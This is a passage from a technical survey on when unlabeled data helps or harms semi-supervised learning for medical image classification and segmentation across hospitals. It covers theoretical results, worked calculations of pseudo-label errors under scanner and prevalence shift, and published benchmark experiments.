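The proof stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others. A threshold rule is still a threshold rule after this change. Any smooth distribution, however clustered, can be made uniform this way, and the uniform problem is exactly as hard as the original. A gap between clusters therefore helps only a learner that also assumes the boundary tends to fall in gaps, which is an assumption about labels.

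Even when each class forms a single cluster, the point where the data are sparsest can be a poor place for the boundary. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, one class spreads twice as widely as the other, and a threshold at the sparsest point makes about a quarter more errors than the best threshold. In a more extreme example, it makes twice as many errors as the best threshold.

These proofs concern simple rules on a single measurement and the worst possible labeling, and their extension to other rules is a conjecture. By contrast, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, published a result in favor of unlabeled data. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, found large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly beats learning from labels alone. A worst-case limit still allows large gains on favorable problems. In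 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that researchers did not yet fully understand when unlabeled data helps.

### When the model is wrong

A limited saving in labels is still a saving. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, showed how unlabeled data can make a classifier worse. They studied models that assume a shape for each class, such as a bell curve, and choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed data most probable. If a share $r$ of the examples has labels, then with ever more data the parameters approach

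$$\theta^*_r=\arg\max_\theta\ \ r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X,Y\mid\theta)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X\mid\theta)\big]$$

The left term is the objective for learning from labeled data, and the right term is the objective for learning from unlabeled data alone.

If some setting of the parameters matches reality, it maximizes both terms, so unlabeled data lower the error by making the estimate more precise without changing its target. If no setting matches reality, the model is misspecified, and the two terms usually have different maxima. When the maximum of the unlabeled term has the higher error, a team that starts with plenty of labels and keeps adding unlabeled data ends up with a worse classifier, because the added data lower $r$.

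Pooling hospitals can produce this situation. In the two-hospital example above, the team could use a model with one bell curve per class. Fitted to labeled images from both hospitals, the model has one curve covering the ill patients and the other covering the healthy ones. Fitted to the unlabeled images, it has one curve covering each hospital, because the scanner gap is the largest difference in the data. With 100 labeled and 9,900 unlabeled images, $r$ is 0.01, so the unlabeled term has 99% of the weight.

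On the public Adult dataset, Cozman and colleagues found that unlabeled records improved a simple classifier with 30 labeled records but made it worse when more records were labeled. They also observed that unlabeled data tends to help in problems with very many features and few labels, because the gain in precision outweighs the added bias. They gave image understanding as a typical example. By that reasoning, a team with 20 labeled scans has more to gain and less to lose from unlabeled scans than a team with 2,000.

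The theorem assumes that labeled and unlabeled data come from the same distribution, so unlabeled images can harm a misspecified model even when all images come from one hospital. Cozman and colleagues deliberately left out distribution shift between the two sets, though they called it a serious problem. Their proof also does not cover the neural network classifiers common in medical imaging, which model $P(Y\mid X)$ directly. They conjectured that any method that benefits from unlabeled data when the model is correct can be harmed by it when the model is incorrect.

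### Self-training when each class is connected

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved conditions under which a student trained on a teacher's pseudo-labels, a procedure known as self-training, corrects the teacher's mistakes. They call two images neighbors if small alterations, such as those used in FixMatch, can make them coincide. Write $\mathcal N(V)$ for all the neighbors of a set of images $V$, and $P_i$ for the distribution of images in class $i$. The class satisfies expansion with factor $c$ if

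$$P_i\big(\mathcal N(V)\big)\ \ge\ \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a$$

Any small group of images in the class must therefore have a neighborhood at least $c$ times its size. The theorem also requires separation, which means that alterations rarely change an image's class. Let $\mu$ be the share of images whose class they do change.

Now let $\bar a$ be the largest fraction of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. Suppose $\bar a$ is below one third and every set up to that size expands by a factor above 3. A student that fits the pseudo-labels, and that also learns to answer consistently on altered images, then has

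$$\text{Err(student)}\ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(teacher)}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $c$ is the smaller of the expansion factor and $1/\bar a$. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, the expansion factor is 6 and $\mu$ is 0.5%, the student's error is at most 5.2%.

The student improves because it must predict the same label for neighboring images. To keep a wrong label on one group of images, it would have to give the neighbors that label too. Most of those neighbors have correct pseudo-labels, so contradicting them would raise the training loss more than correcting the group would.

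The theorem does not require labeled and unlabeled images to come from the same distribution. The labeled images affect the result only through the teacher's mistakes on the unlabeled ones. A teacher from hospital A can therefore produce a better student for hospital B if it labels most of B's images correctly at the start and those images are connected.

Pooling can hide a failure of these conditions. Suppose 80% of the pooled images come from A and 20% from B, with the same disease rate, and the teacher mislabels 5% of ill patients at A and 90% at B. Across the pool it mislabels 22% of ill patients, which is under one third. But B's ill patients make up 20% of the class, and if the scanners differ so much that B's images have neighbors only at B, their neighborhood is the same 20%. The expansion factor is then 1, and the theorem requires more than 3. The teacher labeled only 2% of the class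 correctly at B, and those labels cannot correct the 18% it got wrong there.

Stronger alterations can enlarge the neighborhoods, which Wei and colleagues suggest is one reason heavy distortion works well in practice. Random changes in brightness and contrast that imitate another scanner could make images from A and B neighbors. But alterations strong enough to hide a faint nodule would raise $\mu$ and weaken the guarantee. Wei and colleagues checked expansion on computer-generated images, and medical scans may be less connected.

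The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the unlabeled images come from. If they come from an outside hospital C, the bound limits the student's error at C but not at hospital B.

### Gradual and abrupt shift

If images change little by little from one hospital to the next, a model may be able to adapt to the changes. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies self-training through a chain of intermediate distributions. At each step, the current model pseudo-labels the next set of images, and a new model trains on those pseudo-labels.

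They measure a shift by the distance $\rho$, the farthest that any image must move when one distribution turns into the next, class by class. Their linear classifiers try to keep a margin of $1/R$ between the boundary and the images. If $\rho$ is smaller than this margin and the class proportions do not change, one step of self-training from distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$ gives

$$L(\theta',Q)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

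The loss $L$ counts mistakes and near misses, $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any such classifier reaches on $Q$, and $n$ is the number of unlabeled images. If the shift is half the margin, the factor multiplying the previous loss is 4, so three such steps could raise a loss of 0.1% to 6.4%, even with unlimited images and $\alpha^*=0$. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss does grow exponentially with the number of steps.

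An abrupt shift has no such limit. In another construction, a classifier is perfect on the labeled distribution and wrong on every image two steps later. Self-training directly on those later images leaves it wrong on all of them, because every pseudo-label is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues compared four training methods on artificial data, handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and American school portraits. For the portraits, they trained a model to recognize gender in photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table gives accuracy on the final distribution.

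| Unlabeled images used | Artificial data | Rotated digits | School portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Final distribution only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| All steps, pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| All steps, in order | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same unlabeled images, but putting them in order raised accuracy on the rotated digits from 38.0% to 87.9%. Pooling discards that order, so a team with scans from many hospitals might do better by starting with the hospitals most like its own.

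Adding hospital B's scans to the pool little by little would not make the shift gradual in this sense, because the images themselves have to change in small steps. Kumar and colleagues tried the equivalent with digits, replacing the intermediate rotations with mixtures that contained a growing share of fully rotated images. Accuracy was 33.5%, no better than training directly on the final images. Between two makes of scanner, there may be no intermediate images. The theorem also requires constant class proportions, which is hard to meet because disease rates differ so much between hospitals.

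### Whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label

Schölkopf and colleagues offer a more general test, which depends on what causes what. They assume that a causal mechanism, $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$, contains no information about how often each cause occurs. If a disease causes the appearance of the image, then

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(X\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)$$

and the unlabeled images are a mixture with one component for each disease. The shape of the mixture holds clues to the components, so unlabeled images can help. Predicting the disease from the image runs against the direction of cause, and Schölkopf and colleagues call it anticausal. If the image instead causes the label, $P(Y\mid X)$ is itself the mechanism, and by assumption $P(X)$ contains no information about it. Semi-supervised learning is then pointless.

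Castro and colleagues apply this to medical imaging by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so predicting biopsy results is anticausal. But the edit could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so predicting that verdict is causal. Experts draw outlines based on the pixels they see, so predicting outlines is also causal, and Castro and colleagues see "very little hope" that this task can fundamentally benefit from unlabeled images. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood test results.

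The original evidence is suggestive but thin. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted 31 published regression datasets by causal direction before analyzing the results. Unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can return for seven datasets) but usually helped little in the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). They relied on judgment to sort the datasets and called the analysis preliminary. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern in language data, based on a decipherment experiment and a review of published results.

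In anticausal tasks, the probability of disease given an image, $P(Y\mid X)$, changes when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. Suppose an image is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this image has a 63% chance of being ill at a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, and a 4% chance where 1% are. Prevalence shift therefore affects biopsy-based diagnosis, which is the kind of task where unlabeled images have the best theoretical chance of helping. In a causal task, $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same when only the mix of images changes.

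Results on organ outlining conflict with a strict reading of the causal argument, because some of the largest reported gains from unlabeled medical scans come from this task. The argument can hold only if those gains come from something other than information in $P(X)$ about the labeling rule, or if outlines are less purely causal than they look.

Some of the gains may come from how teams measure them. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* (2026) lists published methods that all used 6 labeled and 56 unlabeled scans, with Dice scores from 68.64% to 81.93%. Some papers report the model from the end of training, while others report the best version saved along the way. That choice alone moved the median score of the paper's own models from 81.08% to 82.22%. A difference of about one point matters when methods score close together, but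 it cannot explain the large gains.

Castro and colleagues themselves offer a better explanation, which is that unlabeled images can stabilize a model that has too few labels, even if the images carry no information about the labeling rule. A network with six labeled scans can fit them in many different ways, and training it to give consistent answers on other scans rules out many of the erratic ones. This agrees with Cozman and colleagues' observation about problems with many features and few labels. If this is the whole explanation, the gain from unlabeled images should shrink toward zero as the labeled set grows.

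It is also doubtful that outlining is purely causal. Schölkopf and colleagues justify their independence assumption on the grounds that mechanisms of nature don't adapt to their inputs, but radiologists learn to outline by looking at scans. They tend to draw lines where the image changes sharply, which is also where the low-density assumption would put them. For an organ with clear edges, such as a kidney, the outline nearly matches the true anatomy, which causes the image. Castro and colleagues raise the same possibility for diagnoses by experts whose labels almost always agree with the biopsy. Unlabeled scans should then help more with outlining kidneys than with outlining tumors whose edges are set by convention.

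With several hospitals, the pessimistic conclusion may not apply, because it assumes that the unlabeled images come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Schölkopf and colleagues separately treat the case where $P(X)$ changes but the correct labeling rule stays the same. A model trained on limited data may then fit that rule well only where labeled images are common. Unlabeled images from hospital B show where else the model has to be accurate.

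*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) turns this idea into a method with a guarantee. The method trains a range of candidate models on one half of the labeled data and a separate model on the other half. It then uses the separate model to pseudo-label the target data and keeps the candidate that best fits those pseudo-labels. No model trains on the pseudo-labels, so wrong ones can lead to a poor choice among the candidates but cannot introduce new errors into the candidates themselves.

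The guarantee holds only under pure covariate shift, and only if every kind of image at the target hospital could also occur in the labeled source data. Both conditions are hard to meet when hospitals label differently or use different scanners. Where they hold, unlabeled scans from the target hospital should help with outlining even if more scans from the source hospital do not.

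## A worked calculation: how a scanner difference produces wrong pseudo-labels

Suppose a model reduces each image to a single score. At hospital A, which supplies the labels, scores follow a bell curve in each group, averaging 0 for healthy patients and 3 for diseased patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Half of the labeled images show disease. The most accurate rule is to classify patients who score above 1.5 as diseased. This rule misclassifies 6.7% of patients, because the cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations from each group's average and 6.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

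Hospital B has a scanner that adds 1 to every score. The patients and the disease are the same as at A, so this is pure covariate shift. If a share $\pi$ of B's patients have the disease, a cut-off at $c$ gives an error of

$$E(c)=(1-\pi)\,\big[1-\Phi(c-1)\big]+\pi\,\Phi(c-4)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With half of B's patients diseased, hospital A's cut-off of 1.5 calls 30.9% of the healthy patients diseased and misses 0.6% of the diseased ones. The error rises from 6.7% to 15.7%.

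### When half the patients are diseased

The model then retrains on B's unlabeled images. It labels each image with the current cut-off, averages the scores in each of the two pseudo-labeled groups, sets the new cut-off midway between the averages, and repeats these steps.

| Round | Average of "healthy" group | Average of "diseased" group | New cut-off | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.50 | 15.7% |
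| 1 | 0.50 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.86 | 2.30 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 3.98 | 2.42 | 6.7% |

The cut-off approaches 2.5, the best possible value for hospital B, and the error returns to the 6.7% that the model had at A, without anyone labeling images from B. This works because the wrongly labeled healthy patients are a minority of the "diseased" group. They pull its average down to 3.57, below the true average of 4, but the new cut-off still moves in the right direction.

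The calculation uses only B's images for retraining. Semi-supervised methods also keep the labeled images from A in the training set, and these would pull the cut-off back toward 1.5.

### When one patient in ten is diseased

Now suppose only 10% of B's patients have the disease, while A's labeled set still has 50%. The error starts at 27.8%, nearly all of it from healthy patients classified as diseased. Retraining moves the cut-off from 1.50 to 1.56, then to 1.61. It settles at 1.74, where the error is 20.7%.

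At that point the model calls 30% of the patients diseased, and two thirds of those are healthy. They hold the average of the "diseased" group at 2.88. The "healthy" group averages 0.61, and the midpoint between the two is 1.74 again, so further rounds change nothing. Starting from a better place does not help either. The best cut-off for this population is

$$c^{*}=\frac{1+4}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=3.23$$

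with an error of 3.4%. If the model began there, the first round would move it to 2.64, and later rounds would take it back to 1.74. The theorem on gradual shift does not cover this case, since it requires constant class proportions.

The table separates the effects of the scanner and the prevalence for this 10% population.

| Rule used at hospital B | Cut-off | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's cut-off, unchanged | 1.50 | 27.8% |
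| After retraining on pseudo-labels | 1.74 | 20.7% |
| A's cut-off, corrected for prevalence only | 2.23 | 10.2% |
| A's cut-off, corrected for the scanner only | 2.50 | 6.7% |
| Corrected for both | 3.23 | 3.4% |

The prevalence part of the problem also occurs with real images. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical classification tasks and varied only the class frequencies in the final test. The gap between predicted probabilities and true frequencies generally grew as the classes became less balanced, up to a ratio of 10 to 1. Cut-offs tuned on balanced data were not suitable for unbalanced data. Adjusting the outputs with an estimate of the new prevalence kept the gap close to zero. The adjustment needs no labels from the new hospital, but it assumes that a given disease looks the same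 in both places. In the worked example, it would account for the step from 27.8% to 10.2% but would not correct the scanner difference.

### What a confidence filter lets through

FixMatch and similar methods keep only confident pseudo-labels. The model from hospital A, trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, gives a patient with score $s$ this probability of disease:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(s-1.5)}}$$

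It reaches 95% at a score of 2.48 and falls to 5% at 0.52. A 95% filter therefore keeps "diseased" labels above 2.48 and "healthy" labels below 0.52, and drops everything in between. The next table gives the share of kept "diseased" labels that are wrong.

| | Same scanner as A | Scanner adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of patients diseased | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 10% of patients diseased | 7.8% | 40.0% |

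Either shift alone raises the share of wrong labels to about 7% or 8%, and both together raise it to 40%. The filter cannot prevent this because it compares each score with those of hospital A's patients. At B, a healthy patient 1.5 standard deviations above average scores 2.5, and the model gives this patient a 95% probability of being ill.

The effect of those wrong labels on the next model depends on how it learns from them. If it uses the averages, as above, the filter helps by removing the many healthy patients who score just above the cut-off, and the first round of retraining moves the cut-off to 1.76 instead of 1.56. If the filter then moves along with the cut-off, the process ends near 2.44 with an error of 7.4%. But a network does not have to use averages. Its loss falls when it reproduces the pseudo-labels, and the old cut-off reproduces all of them because it generated them. A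 classifier that puts its boundary in the middle of the empty gap between 0.52 and 2.48 gets exactly 1.5 again.

There is good evidence beyond this example that confidence becomes unreliable under shift. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks on one public collection of thyroid images and applied them unchanged to another. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.014 to 0.190, and AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787. However, 71.5% of nodules in the first collection were malignant, compared with 38.4% in the second, so the study cannot separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of image differences.

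The same study gives some reason for optimism about better filters. Its system passed an image to a radiologist when the five networks disagreed or when the probability was intermediate, which happened for 31.1% of the images in the first collection and 83.7% in the second, unfamiliar one. The study did not train on the remaining images, so it did not test whether the networks' predictions for them would have made good pseudo-labels.

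Training on a pseudo-label also raises the model's confidence in it, whether the label is right or wrong. Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, call this calibration collapse. The cross-entropy loss for a pseudo-label falls from 0.051 when the model gives it a probability of 0.95 to 0.010 at 0.99, so training pushes the probability toward 1. After that, no confidence threshold can separate the wrong labels from the right ones. Li and Qin propose a separate check of whether two parts of the network agree. They argue from the form of the loss and test their method on three standard segmentation datasets, without a deliberate shift between hospitals.

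### Skew among the images that pass

The filter also changes the mix of classes. The counts below are for 10,000 patients at hospital B, 1,000 of them diseased.

| | Kept as "diseased" | Kept as "healthy" | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 healthy patients | 623 | 2,836 | 5,541 |
| 1,000 diseased patients | 936 | 0 | 64 |

Nearly all the diseased patients pass, but fewer than a third of the healthy ones pass with the right label. The student therefore trains on a set in which 35% of the labels are "diseased", although the true rate is 10%. With A's scanner and the same patients, 11% of the labels would be "diseased".

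Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cuts the share of "diseased" labels that are wrong from 40% to 19%, but it worsens the skew by raising the share of "diseased" labels in the kept set from 35% to 43%. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same trade-off in photographs. When CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the internet, labeled a balanced photograph collection, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the classes even less balanced.

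Wang and colleagues also found skewed pseudo-labels without any distribution shift. They ran FixMatch on small photographs with four labels per class, and the pseudo-labels were heavily unbalanced even though the labeled and unlabeled sets were both balanced. Much of the skew came from confusing similar classes. For example, the model labeled many ships as planes. The skew was worst early in training but persisted. So a scanner difference can add to existing skew, and skewed pseudo-labels do not prove that hospitals differ.

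Their remedy keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the model's predicted class probabilities and subtracts it, on a logarithmic scale, from each new prediction:

$$\tilde f=f-\lambda\log\hat p$$

This makes a class that the model predicts often less likely, and a rare one more likely. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26% over earlier methods when only 0.2% of the images had labels. In the hospital example, it would increase the error. Hospital A's cut-off labels 38% of B's patients as diseased, so the correction favors "diseased" as the less frequent prediction. At full strength ($\lambda=1$), using that 38% for $\hat p$, the cut-off would drop from 1.50 to 1.33 and the error would rise from 27.8% to 33.3%. The correction pushes predictions toward an even split, but in medicine the true split is usually uneven. *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026)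 describes a variant that tracks the average confidence in each class, then lowers it for overconfident classes and raises it for weak ones. This variant has a similar weakness if the model is overconfident about the wrong class for the reason shown above.

### How the teacher and student keep each other's mistakes

The worked example shows the simplest form of confirmation bias, in which a student model reproduces its teacher's labels, becomes the next teacher, and generates the same labels again.

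Experiments on photographs support this account. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that later training could correct early wrong pseudo-labels only slightly, and that better labels at the start improved the final model. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes two remedies: guaranteeing a minimum number of expert-labeled images in every training batch, and blending pairs of images and their labels. Both limit how closely the network can fit its own pseudo-labels, but they add no information about hospital B's scanner because the expert labels still come only from hospital A.

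Averaging the teacher's weights does not remove the error either. A running average cancels mistakes that vary from step to step, but here every student in the average is wrong in the same direction. If the student's cut-off varies between 1.4 and 1.6, the teacher's stays at 1.5, while the correct value at B is 2.5. The average also reacts slowly. Even if the student jumped to 2.5 and stayed there, a teacher with $\alpha=0.999$ would need 693 steps to get from 1.5 to 2.0, and would supply targets from a wrong cut-off throughout.

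Li and Qin make the same point about networks. A teacher that is a smoothed copy of the student makes predictions that are highly correlated with the student's, so it offers little independent correction. They argue this but do not test it in isolation. Mean-teacher training has done worse than the labeled-only baseline on prostate MRI from several hospitals, but those comparisons do not show that the averaging was the cause.

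The consistency loss has a related weakness. It penalizes predictions that change when an image is altered, so it barely penalizes a wrong prediction that stays stable. Suppose that altering an image shifts its score by up to 0.3. A healthy patient at B who scores 2.5 then gets a probability of disease between 0.89 and 0.98, so the squared difference between two altered copies is at most 0.008. For a patient at the cut-off, the probability ranges from 0.29 to 0.71 and the squared difference can reach 0.18.

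Consistency training can make such errors worse, because it pushes the cut-off toward scores that few patients have. When half of B's patients are diseased, the sparsest point between the two groups is 2.5, which is the right cut-off. When only 10% are diseased, there is no sparse point between the groups. The number of patients falls steadily from a peak near a score of 1, and the diseased group is only a bulge in the tail. Consistency training then favors moving the cut-off above every patient's score, where the model calls everyone healthy and has no consistency loss. This model's error is 10%, lower than the 20.7% from retraining on pseudo-labels, so a team that looked only at accuracy might mistake the collapse for an improvement.

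Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Steady Progress Beats Stagnation*, note that a network that has converged gives very stable predictions even when it performs badly. They therefore compared two networks, a conventional one trained from scratch and MedSAM, which other researchers had pretrained on 1.57 million outlined medical images. They trained each on 20 labeled prostate MRI slices from one hospital and unlabeled slices from six. When the labels came from a hospital in Boston, the conventional network reached a Dice score of 41.9% and MedSAM 71.9%. Training them together, with each correcting the other, raised the score to 87.5%.

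This is the best evidence here that a model's own errors limit self-training, because all three runs used the same unlabeled images. It is weaker evidence about stability. When Ma and colleagues weighted the pseudo-labels only by how well the conventional network agreed with its own averaged teacher, the average score over all label sources was 86.23%. Weighting only by agreement with MedSAM gave almost the same score, 86.29%.

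Huang and colleagues' Fix-A-Step compares the directions in which the labeled and unlabeled losses would move the weights at each training step. If the directions differ by 90 degrees or more, it ignores the unlabeled loss for that step. This protects accuracy on images like the labeled ones. It may not catch the error in the worked example, where a cut-off of 1.5 satisfies both A's expert labels and B's wrong pseudo-labels, so the two losses need not conflict.

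### Mixed statistics in batch normalization

Many networks contain batch normalization layers. For each internal measurement $h$, such a layer computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the current batch of images and passes on

$$\hat h=a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that the network learns. If a batch mixes labeled images from A with unlabeled ones from B, both hospitals share one mean. In the worked example with half the patients diseased, A's scores average 1.5 and B's average 2.5, so the shared mean is 2. The layer moves A's images down and leaves B's images high, and the scanner difference survives. Adding unlabeled images has also changed how the network processes the labeled ones.

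Zając, Żołna and Jastrzębski (2019), in *Split Batch Normalization*, computed batch normalization statistics separately for labeled and unlabeled images. They trained mean teacher on CIFAR-10 photographs with 400 labels per class, distorted only the unlabeled images, and ran each experiment twice. The baseline trained only on labeled images reached 79.4% accuracy.

| Unlabeled images | Shared statistics | Separate statistics |
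|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Random contrast | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Inverted colors | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Rotated by 90° | 75.9% | 80.1% |

Separate statistics turned two losses in accuracy into small gains. Random contrast, the distortion most like a scanner difference, did not reduce accuracy even with shared statistics. But on a second set of photographs, with eight animal classes, random contrast cut accuracy from 52.7% to 50.8%, and separate statistics recovered only about half of that loss.

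Zając and colleagues tested whether batch normalization was the root cause by removing it from a different network and repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments. They concluded that it was not, because distorted images could still hurt. Virtual adversarial training, a method that searches for the small image change that most alters the prediction, fell from a baseline of 73.1% to about 70% with inverted or rotated images. Mean teacher, however, never fell more than 0.3 points below the baseline. So for mean teacher, mixed statistics may explain most of the harm in these photographs, though the change of network makes the comparison less direct.

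Using separate statistics for each hospital carries a risk that these experiments did not test. If disease rates are equal, subtracting each hospital's own mean removes the scanner difference exactly and restores the 6.7% error. If 10% of cases at B are diseased, the average score there is only 1.3, because the scanner raises it and the lower prevalence reduces it. Aligning the two averages would then place the cut-off at 1.3 and raise the error from 27.8% to 34.4%. Sharma and Tapadiva saw the same kind of failure when they standardized images of blood samples dominated by one cell type.

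### Outlines that shrink to nothing

In segmentation, every pixel gets its own pseudo-label, and most pixels are background. Suppose each pixel now has a score, averaging 0 for background and 3 for organ at hospital A, and a third hospital's scanner subtracts 1 from every score. A scan from that hospital has 100,000 pixels, 2,000 of them organ. The 95% filter keeps 630 organ pixels with the right label, keeps 138 mislabeled as background, and drops the other 1,232. It also keeps about 92,000 background pixels, so organ's share falls from 2% of the scan to 0.7% of the kept pseudo-labels.

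Training on these labels would push the student toward drawing smaller outlines, and if it becomes the next teacher, the outlines could shrink again. *Noisy Boundaries* (2022) describes the first step for everyday photographs, where a single threshold easily amplifies the imbalance between objects and background in pseudo-labels.

The loss may not pull the outline back. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing and Exploring Intermediate Domains in Mixed Domain Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, use a Dice loss of the form

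$$\mathcal L_{\text{dice}}=1-\frac{2\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i^2+y_i^2)}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of organ at pixel $i$, $y_i$ is the pseudo-label, and $w_i$ is 1 for confident pixels and 0 for the rest. If the pseudo-label is empty, every $y_i$ is 0 and so is the top of the fraction. The loss is then 1 for any outline the student draws, so it gives no reason to draw a better one. Programs usually add a small constant to the top and bottom to avoid dividing zero by zero, and with that constant the loss falls as the outline shrinks.

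Some benchmark scores fit this account. *Dual-supervised Asymmetric Co-training for Semi-supervised Medical Domain Generalization* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an earlier method that gives more weight to pseudo-labels that stay stable when the image style changes. The task was to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the smaller optic cup inside it. The labels covered 10% of one hospital's images, and the test images came from a hospital not used in training. The Dice score for the cup was 84.6%, 31.2% or 20.7%, depending on which hospital supplied the labels, while the score for the disc never fell below 80%.

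If the outlines shrink during training, a small structure should disappear while the larger one around it survives. But a Dice score of 20.7% could equally come from cups drawn too large or in the wrong place. The drift toward empty outlines is therefore still a conjecture. Measuring the area of the pseudo-labels after each round of training would test it.

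## Controlled experiments that mismatch the unlabeled images on purpose

The worked example is a calculation of the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, and experimenters can measure that harm by choosing which images go into the unlabeled set. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) did this in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs. Their model learned to tell six kinds of animal apart from 400 labeled images of each. The unlabeled images always came from four classes, at first deer, dogs, frogs and horses. The team then replaced the animals one class at a time, until only airplanes, cars, ships and trucks remained.

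As the mismatch grew, several methods made more errors than the labeled-only baseline. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and saw accuracy fall from 86.4% to 78.5% for FixMatch and from 79.6% to 73.8% for mean teacher. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for the mismatched images, which they note might narrow the gap. Each vehicle class added to the unlabeled set also replaced an animal class, so the drop could come from adding vehicles or from removing animals.

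Oliver and colleagues also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the gains, mostly by comparing against weak baselines. They gave the baseline the same 1,000 tuning trials as every semi-supervised method. The Π-model, which penalizes differences between two noisy passes through the same network, cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37% in their version, compared with 34.85% to 12.36% in its original paper. A network pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs, then trained further on the 4,000 labeled images, reached 12.09% error, lower than every semi-supervised method they tested.

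### Unrelated images that helped

Mismatched images do not always hurt. Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2020), in *MixMOOD*, ran 90 mismatch scenarios with MixMatch, a method that combines pseudo-labels, consistency training and image blending. MixMatch makes two altered copies of each unlabeled image and averages the model's predictions for them into $\bar p$. It then sharpens the average with a temperature $T$ below 1:

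$$\tilde y_c=\frac{\bar p_c^{\,1/T}}{\sum_k \bar p_k^{\,1/T}}$$

If the two copies get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for a disease, the average is 0.7, and with $T=0.25$ the pseudo-label becomes 0.97. MixMatch has no confidence threshold, so it uses every unlabeled image. Next it blends pairs of images, labeled or not, together with their labels:

$$\tilde x=\beta x+(1-\beta)x',\qquad \tilde y=\beta y+(1-\beta)y'$$

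The weight $\beta$ is random but at least 0.5, so the first image always makes up at least half of the blend. Blends whose first image is labeled go into the labeled loss, so unlabeled images affect training through both parts of the loss.

In each scenario, the model learned five classes from a benchmark, and the team changed only the unlabeled images. The table gives accuracy with 60 labeled images. In the last four rows, the unlabeled set contained none of the five classes.

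| Unlabeled images | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| None (labeled-only baseline) | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| The same five classes | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| The other five classes | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Related images (house numbers, shop photographs) | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| Unrelated photographs | 63.7% | 69.0% |
| Random noise, the worse of two kinds | 44.2% | 27.6% |

Adding unrelated photographs, none of which showed a digit, raised accuracy on the digits by 18 points. The model can't have learned from these photographs how to tell digits apart, so the gain must come from steadier training, as Castro and colleagues suggest for organ outlines. With only 60 labels, training had a lot of room to become steadier. Oliver and colleagues used 2,400 labels and found that mismatched images hurt performance. This difference fits Cozman and colleagues' argument that unlabeled data help most when labels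 are scarce, although the two experiments also used different methods.

Using house numbers as the unlabeled images for handwritten digits gave up nearly all of the gain, even though both sets show digits. The distance between the two image sets, which the team measured on the features of a generic network before any training, was a better guide than subject. For the digits, the distance was 1.3 for the other five classes, 15.2 for unrelated photographs, 42.0 for house numbers and 86.2 for one kind of noise, and accuracy fell in the same order. However, these sets differ a great deal, and Aubreville's distance measure did not track the losses between slide scanners, where the differences are subtler.

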